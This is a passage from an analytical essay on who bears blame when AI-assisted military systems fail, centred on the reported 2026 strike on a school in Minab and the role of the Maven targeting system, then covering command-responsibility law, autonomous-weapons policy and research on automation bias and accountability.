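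In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a note about them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on Los Angeles Times reporting, explains that commanders never received the note because the analyst's digital tool had no link to the official target database. Others later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

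According to CNN, commanders did receive a different warning, from both MIDB and MARS, that information about Iranian targets needed updating before use. Yuan writes that Pentagon leaders were pressing lower-ranking officers to supply targets quickly, so analysts first updated the ones that seemed most dangerous to American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. The base in Minab was a lower priority. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway, which two of CNN's sources attributed to "expediency".

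The difference matters because nobody can fairly blame a commander for ignoring a note that never arrived. In CNN's account, though, commanders had warnings and passed over them. It is still unclear how specific those warnings were. Commanders can learn less about any one target from a warning that covers a large share of the targets in a country, much as the operators at Three Mile Island could learn little about the valve from a hundred alarms.

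The military also has an optional procedure called "target vetting" for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

### What AI did

Central Command used the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other data. Maven included Claude, Anthropic's language model. With Maven's help, American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

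Accounts differ on AI's role in the Minab strike. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* refers to the school's place on an "AI-generated target list" but also calls AI's part in the strike unclear. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, by contrast, former military leaders said that the base was probably on a list the United States had compiled over decades, and that AI mainly helped to find unknown or moving targets. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* adds that Claude does not create targets directly but helps to identify places of interest for intelligence officers.

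The former military leaders' account fits the other evidence better. In a July letter to Hegseth, Democratic senator Kaine (2026) states that the school stayed on the target list for years while the military kept revalidating it. If so, Maven did not put it there. Maven may still have influenced when or how quickly the building came up for a strike, but nothing published so far establishes that.

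AI also seems to have done little to check the target. After the strike, Central Command upgraded Maven so that it could reassess the intelligence behind a target, which suggests Maven was not doing so reliably in February.

Bloomberg reported in September that the Pentagon's internal investigation had attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, satellite images that nobody had updated in time, and excessive trust in AI. Vedomosti's *в США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), a short Russian summary, does not explain the last of these causes. Excessive trust in AI could have played a part even if humans made the target list, because officers who see a target in a sophisticated system may assume that someone, or something, has verified it. That would be automation bias even if the software had never recommended the school.

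### Whom each explanation protects

Old data was the first explanation to reach the press. The explanation is true, but it was also convenient for Central Command, because the outdated coordinates came from the DIA. When Bloomberg asked the DIA about the flaws in its databases, a spokesperson did not address them directly and pointed to the thorough work of its analysts. Old data is also only part of the explanation, because somebody had to decide to rely on it.

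CNN's sources put more of the blame on the senior commanders who approved the targets. This account protects the analysts and the DIA, whose databases had carried the warnings. Because the sources are anonymous, nobody outside CNN can tell whether they have an interest in that version. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, made a similar criticism under his own name, telling the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Shanahan once led Project Maven, the Pentagon's early AI programme, so he may also prefer an explanation that doesn't blame the technology.

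ProPublica reported that the Pentagon had been close to carrying out a plan to reduce civilian deaths when Trump's officials sidelined it in 2025. Amnesty International USA accuses Trump and Hegseth of slashing programmes that protected civilians. Such criticism blames political leaders and partly excuses the officers who had to work without that help. The cuts did not cause the original error, which was at least six years old by then. They may have removed people who would have caught it, but no public evidence shows that those people would have looked at this building.

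No official seems to have publicly blamed a particular analyst. If an official does, that analyst could easily become a moral crumple zone. Analysts had to maintain an ageing database by hand and were told which targets to update first. At least one of them had spotted the problem.

A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. This account, an example of Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, is probably the most accurate description of what happened. The official also cited this complexity to explain why the investigation was taking so long, and the delay protects everyone involved from blame while it lasts.

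Judged by how much control they actually had, the senior commanders probably deserve the largest share of the blame among those directly involved, if CNN's account is right. They had the authority to remove the target or order a check, and they knew that much of the intelligence was old. They also had time to check, because a building does not move and Yuan's account suggests that analysts had put this site among the less urgent targets. The commanders' own leaders pressed them to move quickly and therefore share the fault.

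As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have announced any discipline or charges, though it has released so little information that unannounced ones are hard to rule out.

Lawyers have debated what accountability would require. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires of an attacker. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum's *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026) examined whether the available evidence showed a violation of that law. Their *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (2026), published the next day, addressed American accountability under it. A country can break this law without any individual being guilty of a crime, so a finding against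 the United States would not by itself identify anyone to prosecute.

### Whether the machine took the blame

In the reverse of a moral crumple zone, a machine gets more of the blame than its part in the failure justifies, which protects the humans who had real control from some of the blame they deserve. This is tempting for an institution under pressure, because nobody can court-martial software and "the algorithm failed" makes a decision sound like an accident. Blaming a machine is sometimes fair, as with the Therac-25, which really was defective.

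Some coverage of Minab fits this description. An essay excerpted in Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* objects to such coverage, noting that the school's classification came from an outdated DIA database. O'Connor's article on the wider war has a headline about betrayal by AI, but in the text former officials say that the systems largely worked as programmed and that their users may have been unable to keep up.

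The people with the most to gain from blaming AI have mostly not done so. Semafor's sources blamed humans. Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select targets by itself and that commanders decide on every strike. According to Amnesty, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the company's software had helped select targets, and noted that a human makes the final decision. Trump did bring up AI in July, but to suggest, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the school might be AI-generated.

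Minab is therefore a poor example of the reverse case. The Pentagon relies on Maven, and Palantir and Anthropic have reputations to protect, so all three have reason to stress that a human decided. This is closer to what Elish originally described, except that nobody has named the human, and for now that secrecy protects the people involved better than blaming the software would. If the Pentagon eventually names a junior officer who had little chance to check the target, that person will be a moral crumple zone, but the term will hardly apply to a senior commander who overrode a clear warning.

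The reported finding of "excessive trust in AI" could still be used to shield them. It criticizes people without identifying anyone, and it makes the technology sound like the source of the trouble. Investigators would need to explain who trusted which output, and what that person could have checked instead.

### More AI to check the targets

Central Command responded by using more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, summarising another Bloomberg report from September, describes dozens of changes that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made to the system. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more open-source information, and Central Command has strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. TIME's *Palantir's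 New Pitch* (2026) reported in November that Palantir had made civilian protection part of its sales pitch.

These changes might well have saved the school. It had been visible online for years, and even an automatic comparison with a public map, which some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times, could have flagged it as a doubtful target. Such flags give commanders more real control.

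They already had the authority to stop a strike, though, and in CNN's account, commanders had a warning and went ahead. Another flag helps only if someone has to resolve it before the strike, and no published description makes clear whether the new procedures require this. A flag that a commander can dismiss may do little more than create a record to use against the commander, like the policies Uber's drivers had to sign.

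Maven also cannot correct the official databases, so an analyst may settle a question about a building while the wrong entry stays in MIDB, where someone else can find it later. Officers who get used to Maven's flags may also assume that a target without one is safe to strike, which is also a form of automation bias.

The changes do little to address the shortage of time and skilled people. After the Patriot shootdowns, commanders accepted slower decisions in return for more control. Central Command has instead tried to add checks through the same system that lets it strike so quickly. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Shanahan said the targeting profession had withered over two decades, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people for it. Software can direct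 the remaining specialists to the most doubtful targets, but the specialists still need time to examine those targets and commanders who are willing to wait.

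## What the law holds a commander responsible for

Even if senior commanders approved the Minab strike knowing that much of their intelligence was old, a prosecutor would struggle to convict them of a war crime. Commanders can be criminally liable for attacks they order themselves. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they can also be liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The best-known version of this doctrine is in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). The United States has not joined the court, but American military law has a similar doctrine.

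### Article 28 and a bus

Suppose an army has tested an autonomous drone and approved it for attacking military trucks. A colonel allows it to search an area of four square kilometres between 8 and 10 a.m., and a lieutenant's crew launches it. At 9:20 the drone mistakes a bus for an army truck and kills 12 passengers.

To convict the colonel under Article 28, a prosecutor must show that she was a superior with effective control over the people who committed the crime. International courts take effective control to mean the practical ability to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, regardless of the formal chain of command. The colonel can give the lieutenant orders and have him disciplined, so she has effective control over him.

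The people under the colonel's control must also have committed a crime that the ICC can try, and the case against her fails on this requirement. The crew launched an approved weapon into an authorised area, expecting it to attack trucks. If none of them committed a war crime, she can't be responsible for one as their superior.

Article 28 also requires that the colonel knew her forces were committing or about to commit crimes, or that she should have known in the circumstances, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. Knowing that the drone sometimes misidentifies vehicles isn't enough, because an error rate is not a crime that someone is about to commit. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of these weapons will probably not know who or what they will strike, or when and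 where. This uncertainty is a strong reason to restrict the weapons, but it also makes the required knowledge harder to prove.

Finally, the colonel is liable only if she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent the crimes or have them punished. She could have closed the area before the morning buses started running, and she should have the strike investigated afterwards. But failing to do either would not make her guilty under Article 28 unless someone under her control had committed a crime.

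The result changes if a person behaves criminally. If the lieutenant knew that a bus was coming and launched the drone to kill the passengers, he committed a war crime. The colonel would be liable too if she did nothing despite having good reason to expect the crime, perhaps because he had done it before.

### Why the drone is not a subordinate

A prosecutor might try to save the case by treating the drone as the subordinate. Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, makes a similar comparison in *Conscientious Centaurs*, pointing out that a Marine on deployment is in effect autonomous, yet the company commander feels responsible for what the Marine does and may even be legally accountable for it.

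He is writing mainly about the moral burden on people who use autonomous weapons, and the comparison is plausible there. It doesn't work in criminal law, which treats the drone as a weapon and the colonel as one of the people who used it. Unlike a drone, a Marine can understand an order, decide to break the law and stand trial. The ICC can try only human beings, and its crimes generally require intent and knowledge, which the law does not attribute to machines. A commander also can't punish a drone or hand it over to prosecutors.

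A prosecutor would therefore have to charge the colonel directly, for ordering the attack. But the war crime of attacking civilians requires intentionally directing an attack at them, and she meant to destroy trucks. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind. The mistake need not be reasonable, although judges are less likely to believe that someone made an absurd one. Another war crime covers attacks that the accused knew would cause clearly excessive harm to civilians, but the colonel did not expect to hit a bus.

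Recklessness is harder to classify. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians when it tried Stanislav Galić, a general who had commanded the siege of Sarajevo. ICC judges have required that the accused was virtually certain of the result. If the colonel knew that the drone could not tell buses from trucks and sent it along a bus route anyway, she would be at serious risk of conviction under the Galić standard but might escape it under the ICC's.

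A court can therefore convict the colonel for negligently failing to notice that her soldiers are murdering civilians, but not for negligently sending a weapon that kills civilians by mistake.

### Career sanctions

Mistakes that fall well short of a war crime can still end a commander's career. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and attacked it, killing 42 people. US Central Command concluded that this was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The military still disciplined 16 people, with measures that included reprimands and removal from command, but prosecuted none of them.

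A superior can remove an officer for "loss of confidence" without proving any offence. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of a Navy captain who loses her post over a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep. Sanchez pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty after the McCain collision. American military courts can convict someone of that offence for negligence alone, but prosecutors must prove the negligence beyond reasonable doubt.

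The colonel is therefore more likely to face career blame than a war-crime conviction, but that doesn't make career blame likely. Although the Navy removed five commanders above Sanchez, no commander's career appears to have suffered over the Patriot shootdowns, and the Pentagon has announced no discipline over Minab. Because a superior needs so little proof to blame a commander, much depends on whether the institution wants to hold somebody responsible.

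Moral crumple zones are more likely to form here than in a war-crimes court, which has to ask what the colonel knew and intended. A general who has lost confidence in her can act without asking that, and may need no evidence beyond a map she signed.

### Whether less control means less liability

Under a test based on effective control, commanders might seem to benefit from having less of it. The case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, gives this worry some support. In 2016 the ICC convicted him as the commander of a militia that had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. Its appeal judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two, partly because they found that the trial judges had not sufficiently considered how difficult it was to command troops who were in another country.

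The effect is smaller with autonomous weapons, because Article 28 is about control over people. If the colonel chose a drone that nobody could recall, she would have as much authority over her crew as before. She could do less once the drone was in the air, but a court could examine her decision to launch it.

Commanders are probably more tempted to stay ignorant. A colonel who never asks how often the drone makes mistakes can more easily claim that she made an honest mistake herself. The law discourages this when her soldiers commit crimes, because she can be held responsible if she "should have known" about them, but the crime of intentionally attacking civilians has no "should have known" standard.

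### Directive 3000.09

Under American policy, commanders remain responsible, but the policy doesn't specify how much control they must have. The main document is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. These weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person need not approve every strike. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that commanders and operators must use the weapons with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

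The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. The colonel's drone would have met this requirement, because it hit the bus within her area and her two hours.

Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. Breaking Defense reported that the deputy defence secretary can waive most of this review "in cases of urgent military need", and that as of 2019 no weapon had been required to go through the review. Congress now requires notice of any waiver within 30 days, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws. A commander in the field depends on these reviews because she cannot test the weapon herself.

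In June 2026, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest available.

*Defining Autonomy*, by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the memorandum as placing accountability at every level of command. That reading is too generous about mistaken strikes, because the clause makes commanders accountable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, and doesn't mention whom a weapon hits. The researchers also want the directive to cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. This would matter if a system like Maven went from helping to find targets to ordering strikes.

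Congress may add more detail. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would require ways to stop a weapon, enough data for people to monitor it, and records of how it selected its targets. These records would show what the drone detected and what it reported, which could protect the colonel as well as incriminate her. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon.

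### The Geneva talks

Governments have spent years discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that they still have no internationally agreed definition. By December 2025, an expert group had provisionally agreed to describe them as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025).

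*Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, describes the March 2026 session, where the main dispute was over control. The paper was published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. More than 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or something similar. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It argued that no single standard could suit every weapon and mission, and that existing law already made humans accountable.

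The American wording mainly describes the commander's attitude, and the colonel could satisfy it by sincerely and carefully relying on a drone that she could not stop. A government that insists on a commander's accountability without guaranteeing her any particular level of control has created most of the conditions for a moral crumple zone. Mako and Al-Thani see a related danger in Gaza, where Israeli operators reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. They worry that even a flexible standard of judgment can become supervision in name only when there are too many targets.

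The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), but reported that a record number of states supported negotiating binding rules. In August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 such states, 66 of them members of the convention.

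These states hoped to start negotiations at the convention's Review Conference in November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Russia and the United States pressed for weaker wording, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" even after the majority made large concessions. In the early hours of 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". It left open whether the instrument would be binding, and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was dropped. For now, each country decides for itself how much control its commanders need.

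### Who should answer for the bus

Twelve people are dead even if nobody committed a crime. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) complains that years of scholarship have not resolved the responsibility gap, and that much of the discussion has shifted to legal compliance, although lawful conduct is not always ethical.

Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument that nobody could fairly take the blame runs roughly as follows:

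1. People can fight a war justly only if someone is fairly answerable for the deaths in it.
2. A truly autonomous weapon chooses its targets in ways that its programmers and commanders can neither predict nor control.
3. It is unfair to blame people for what they can neither predict nor control.
4. Blaming the weapon is pointless, because nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
5. Nobody is therefore fairly answerable for the weapon's choices, and it is wrong to use it in war.

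The claim about prediction and control is the weakest in the colonel's case. She could find out whether buses used the road, even though she could not predict this one. Sparrow considered a similar reply, that commanders accept the risk of a weapon going astray as they do with artillery. He thought holding them responsible was less fair the more the weapon chose for itself. His argument is stronger for a weapon that learns during a war and searches widely than for a drone that searches for trucks for two hours.

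An army that followed Sparrow would not use such weapons, so its commanders could not become crumple zones for them. If armies use them anyway, his argument implies that it is unfair to blame any commander for what the weapons do. An article in The Jerusalem Post also warns of unfair blame. It argues that the last soldier in the chain may become a "moral crumple zone" because there are objections to blaming the commander, the engineer or the state. It proposes holding the state responsible first.

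Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard agreed in 2022 that autonomous weapons are unpredictable, but thought a person could still take responsibility for them. In their view, responsibility is meaningful if others assign it fairly and the person accepts it as a judgment on their own character. Someone who knows that the weapon may do something unforeseen can accept responsibility in advance and hope that it doesn't. They called this a "moral gambit" and defended it for non-lethal weapons but not for lethal ones, so their defence would not cover the colonel's drone.

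The weak point is consent. Filler mentions critics who doubt that soldiers can freely consent to biological enhancements inside a military hierarchy, and the same doubt applies to an officer whose superiors expect her to use the drone. Even if she consented freely, she would have no more control. It might be fair to ask her to answer to the victims' families, as she had promised to do, but blaming her for something she could not have prevented would make her a moral crumple zone, even if she had agreed to it.

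Filler rejects the idea that the technology creates a responsibility gap. He reasons that the law has never required weapons to have intentions, only that commanders reasonably foresee their effects. A commander exercises that judgment when she sets a weapon's limits, so she remains responsible even though she has delegated the execution. If a system is too unpredictable for her to reasonably foresee its effects, she should not use it. He therefore considers any remaining gap a "deliberate or negligent institutional choice".

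This is a good answer to institutions that blame the algorithm. Filler recognises that senior leaders may plead ignorance while people below them are held accountable. But he also argues that when an algorithm trained in one environment fails in another, the fault lies with the human who relied on its certification without considering the context. The colonel may have no access to the training data and no authority to repeat the tests. If the institution made the bad choice, treating her responsibility as absolute could make her the crumple zone for it.

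In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, argues that commanders should be held responsible for decisions they can make slowly and with adequate information. He says a person who approves a machine's targets within seconds is not exercising judgment. He draws on the war in Ukraine, where jamming near the front often cuts the link between drone and operator, and where operators have too many targets to review.

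Carey proposes that commanders choose each weapon's program, which sets the targets it may attack, the rules it applies and its degree of autonomy. They would also divide the map into cells, give each a risk rating, and limit how much autonomy a weapon could have in each cell and for how long. In a cell with a hospital, they would allow only weapons with a higher certification or require direct human control. Crews would load the map before launch, so the limits would work without a radio link. A weapon would switch to its most restrictive mode when its time ran out or it crossed a boundary.

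After the bus strike, investigators could ask whether someone had wrongly marked the area as free of civilians, whether the drone had been certified honestly, and whether the colonel's limits suited the mission. They might find fault with her, her intelligence staff or the people who certified the drone. Of the four approaches, this one does the most to prevent a crumple zone without giving up the weapons, because it bases the colonel's blame on a choice she really controlled. The time limits might also prevent an error like the outdated database entry at Minab, if somebody rechecked a cell before renewing it.

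The scheme could still create crumple zones if certification worked as it did for the autopilot on Flight 447. Once the drone had officially performed as certified, investigators could look for error only in the colonel's map. Carey also expects AI to draft these maps eventually, with humans making the final decisions. A colonel who had to approve hundreds of cells in a short time would again be taking responsibility for a machine's judgment. Carey answers that armies can make the cells large enough for a person to review properly, but larger cells are also more likely to include places civilians use, such as a bus route.

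## Whether blame makes supervisors demand control or avoid the role

An officer who knows what happened to Sanchez and Butler may expect to take the blame for the next machine that fails on her watch, whether or not she could have stopped it. She can demand real control before she accepts the job, avoid the job, or accept it as it stands and keep a record showing that she followed every procedure, so that the blame falls elsewhere or does her less damage.

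People who want to hold supervisors strictly to account are counting on the prospect of blame to make them demand control. But it may mostly drive good supervisors away, or keep them in the role without making anything safer.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a commander values a post supervising an autonomous system at 2 and refusing it at 0, in units that could stand for money, promotion or satisfaction. There is a 2 percent chance that the system will start to fail during her tour. As a nominal supervisor she averts 10 percent of failures, and with real control 70 percent. If she doesn't avert a failure, she takes the full blame, however little she could have done about it. B is the harm that blame does to her, and C is the burden of getting real control, for instance delays, extra training and arguments with superiors. These numbers are invented.

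The three choices are then worth:

- nominal role: 2 − (0.02 × 0.9 × B) = 2 − 0.018B
- real control: 2 − C − (0.02 × 0.3 × B) = 2 − C − 0.006B
- refusal: 0

| Cost of blame (B) | Cost of control (C) | Nominal role | Real control | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 | 2 − 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | Demand control |
| 100 | 3 | 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 | 2 − 3 − 0.6 = −1.6 | Accept the nominal role |
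| 150 | 3 | 2 − 2.7 = −0.7 | 2 − 3 − 0.9 = −1.9 | Refuse |
| 220 | 1 | 2 − 3.96 = −1.96 | 2 − 1 − 1.32 = −0.32 | Refuse |

More blame can lead her to demand control, but it can also lead her to refuse the role. When the burden of control is 1, she accepts the nominal role if the burden of blame is below about 83, demands control if it is between 83 and 167, and refuses the role above that. When the burden of control is above about 1.33, she never demands control, and rising blame moves her directly from accepting the nominal role to refusing it. An institution that wants its supervisors to insist on control may therefore achieve more by making control less burdensome than by increasing blame.

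A paper defence can make the nominal role worth more to the commander than real control. Suppose the paperwork takes 0.2 off the value of either role and halves the blame. With B at 100, the nominal role with paperwork is worth 2 − 0.2 − 0.9 = 0.9. Real control, which reduces the role's value by 1, is worth 0.4 without the paperwork and 0.5 with it. But in the nominal role, failures still get past her in 1.8 percent of tours, compared with 0.6 percent under real control.

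Blaming supervisors only in proportion to the control they actually had would be fairer, but it would also leave nominal supervisors with little to fear and so little reason to ask for more control. Investigators can avoid this by also considering the control a supervisor could reasonably have obtained. An officer whose superior denied her request for a way to stop the system would then be blamed less than one who never asked, and the superior would have to explain the denial.

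Serving officers often cannot turn down a posting, so the option worth 0 is unavailable to them. With B at 220, a commander who has to take the post does best to demand control if the burden of control is 1, because she then loses 0.32 instead of 1.96. If the burden is 3, she loses at least 1.96 either way, so she has good reason to look for a way to avoid that loss while staying in the post. She may switch the system off and do the work by older methods, or pass its decisions up to someone more senior, as happened with Patriot after the 2003 shootdowns. Either may be sensible, but both give up some of the speed that justified the system.

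The example leaves out the commander's concern for the people a failure might kill. Like extra blame, that concern gives the commander more reason to want control, though paperwork can reduce only the blame.

### Whether answerable people check the machine

Blame might also make a supervisor more careful within the same role. Experiments on automation bias have tested this, and baseline performance in them was poor. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes a simulated flying task on a computer in which 80 students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced the events. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

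The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while those without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them although their other instruments contradicted the aid. Students with the aid still got more right overall than those without it, about 89 events against 84, so removing it would have made the results worse.

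In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which people made fewer such errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This gives some support to the idea that blame will make supervisors more watchful.

Professionals seem harder to influence. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots of highly automated aircraft simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Those who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. But the researchers found that pattern only when they went back through the data, and it may just mean that careful pilots also feel responsible.

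The difference may exist because pilots already answer for everything that happens on board, so a researcher's questions add little pressure. If so, the threat of extra blame might also have little effect on commanders, who are used to answering for a great deal.

The pilots also tended to remember seeing expected signs that had not been there. A supervisor could therefore give investigators an honest account that is wrong. This is a legitimate reason to keep records, because notes made at the time can correct an officer's memory as well as protect her from her superiors.

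### Answering for the method or the result

What people have to answer for seems to matter as much as whether they have to answer at all. In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability and concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically under rather special conditions. People must know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. That audience must be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached the decision more than about a particular result.

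A commander who expects blame after a failure can count on few of these conditions. The people judging her will know the outcome, and they may have settled on an explanation within days, as the press did after Three Mile Island.

Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where people answer for how they decided, from outcome accountability, where they answer for the result. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) summarises laboratory work that mostly favours process accountability. People who expected to explain their method searched for information more thoroughly, judged probabilities more accurately and were less likely to let past investment keep them on a failing course. One explanation is that answering for results adds stress without showing people how to improve them.

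But in a 2011 experiment by de Langhe and colleagues, outcome accountability improved performance on tasks that required judging the whole picture instead of analysing it step by step. It can also push people to look for a better method than the official one. In a ten-month forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, volunteers scored on accuracy did somewhat better than those scored on their reasoning.

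The laboratory results may also fail to carry over to organisations, for a reason that bears on the paper defence. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which methods the evaluators would approve of, so they had to think of reasons that would satisfy anyone. An employer usually writes the approved method down, so the safest course is to follow it and be able to prove it, even if the method is bad. Patil and colleagues add that the tone of the demand for an account matters. Participants who answered for their method were usually interviewed, which may have made them feel respected, whereas people react badly to controls that imply they are lazy or incompetent.

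Tetlock and Mellers apply these ideas to intelligence agencies in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. Critics of process accountability fear that analysts will put on a show of rigour to "deflect annoying questions from external critics", and will put effort into impressing their superiors that should go into understanding the world. Critics of outcome accountability fear that analysts will stay close to the consensus forecast because they believe they can't all be fired. An officer who signs off targets could similarly complete every box on a form without examining the building, or make sure that several colleagues have approved the same strike.

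Tetlock and Mellers also explain why pressure alone can't prevent mistakes when evidence is ambiguous. They imagine forecasters who must decide which countries are secretly building nuclear weapons. Some innocent countries look guilty and some guilty ones look innocent, so forecasters will make mistakes however severe the penalty. Pressure only changes which mistakes they make. Those who fear missing a weapons programme will raise more false alarms, and those who fear raising a false alarm will miss more programmes.

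When a Patriot crew can't tell whether a symbol on its screen is an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft, fear of firing too late makes it more likely to hit a friendly aircraft, while fear of blame for a wrong shot makes it more likely to let a real missile through. Only better information can reduce both kinds of error.

### Feeling responsible without having control

Supervisors can only demand control if they notice that they lack it, and an online experiment suggests that they may not. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to watch over a simulated delivery drone. The drone ran into trouble ten times, for instance in bad weather, and each time the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, which left six, four, two or one available, depending on the group.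 A correct action remained available in the first nine rounds, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

Afterwards, participants who had been left with a single action felt less responsible than everyone else, but those who could choose between two actions felt about as responsible as those who could choose among six. Participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. The paper is inconsistent about whether the groups judged the AI's responsibility differently. According to the abstract, they did not, but the results include a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

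In this drone task, restricting people's choices improved their decisions only when it left them with one action, which was also when they felt least responsible. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may restrict choices as long as a meaningful choice remains, and warn against "pseudo-choices" that only look meaningful.

The experiment measured feelings, and participants had no chance to turn down the job. They were also not experts and knew that no real drone would crash. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that blame will lead people to demand control, because a supervisor with two buttons, neither of which can prevent the accident, may feel fully responsible and see no reason to complain.

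Feeling responsible doesn't guarantee action either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research in which people accepted responsibility while operating an autonomous vehicle, but their sense of being in charge had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control when something went wrong. Military systems may also weaken the feeling of responsibility. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Cummings, who later testified against Tesla in the Card Sound Road case, warned that the screens of military decision aids could act as a "moral buffer" between people and the effects of their decisions. This was an argument about design, and Cummings had not surveyed officers.

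A supervisor who does see the problem may be able to demand something easier to provide than a way to stop the machine. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish live supervision from the slower work of monitoring a system's record over weeks and having the system retrained or redesigned. An officer may be unable to stop a fast weapon once she has launched it, but she could ask to see its error record and to have a say in whether it stays in service.

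Some people accept blame without even nominal control. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) asked 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, to imagine a self-driving ambulance whose crew did not need to touch the wheel or pedals. Twenty-one said the crew on board would be most responsible for a crash on an ordinary journey, and 19 said so for a crash on an emergency call. Respondents who named the crew in both cases gave it about 85 percent of the responsibility on average.

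One of the 34 commented that they would not use automated driving if the driver might have to answer for a crash. This is a clear example of avoiding the role, but it is only one person's comment on an imaginary vehicle. The majority's answer may be more informative about the armed forces. In a uniformed service with a strong sense of duty, people may treat responsibility as part of the job without asking whether they have enough control to match it.

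### Air traffic controllers who stopped reporting

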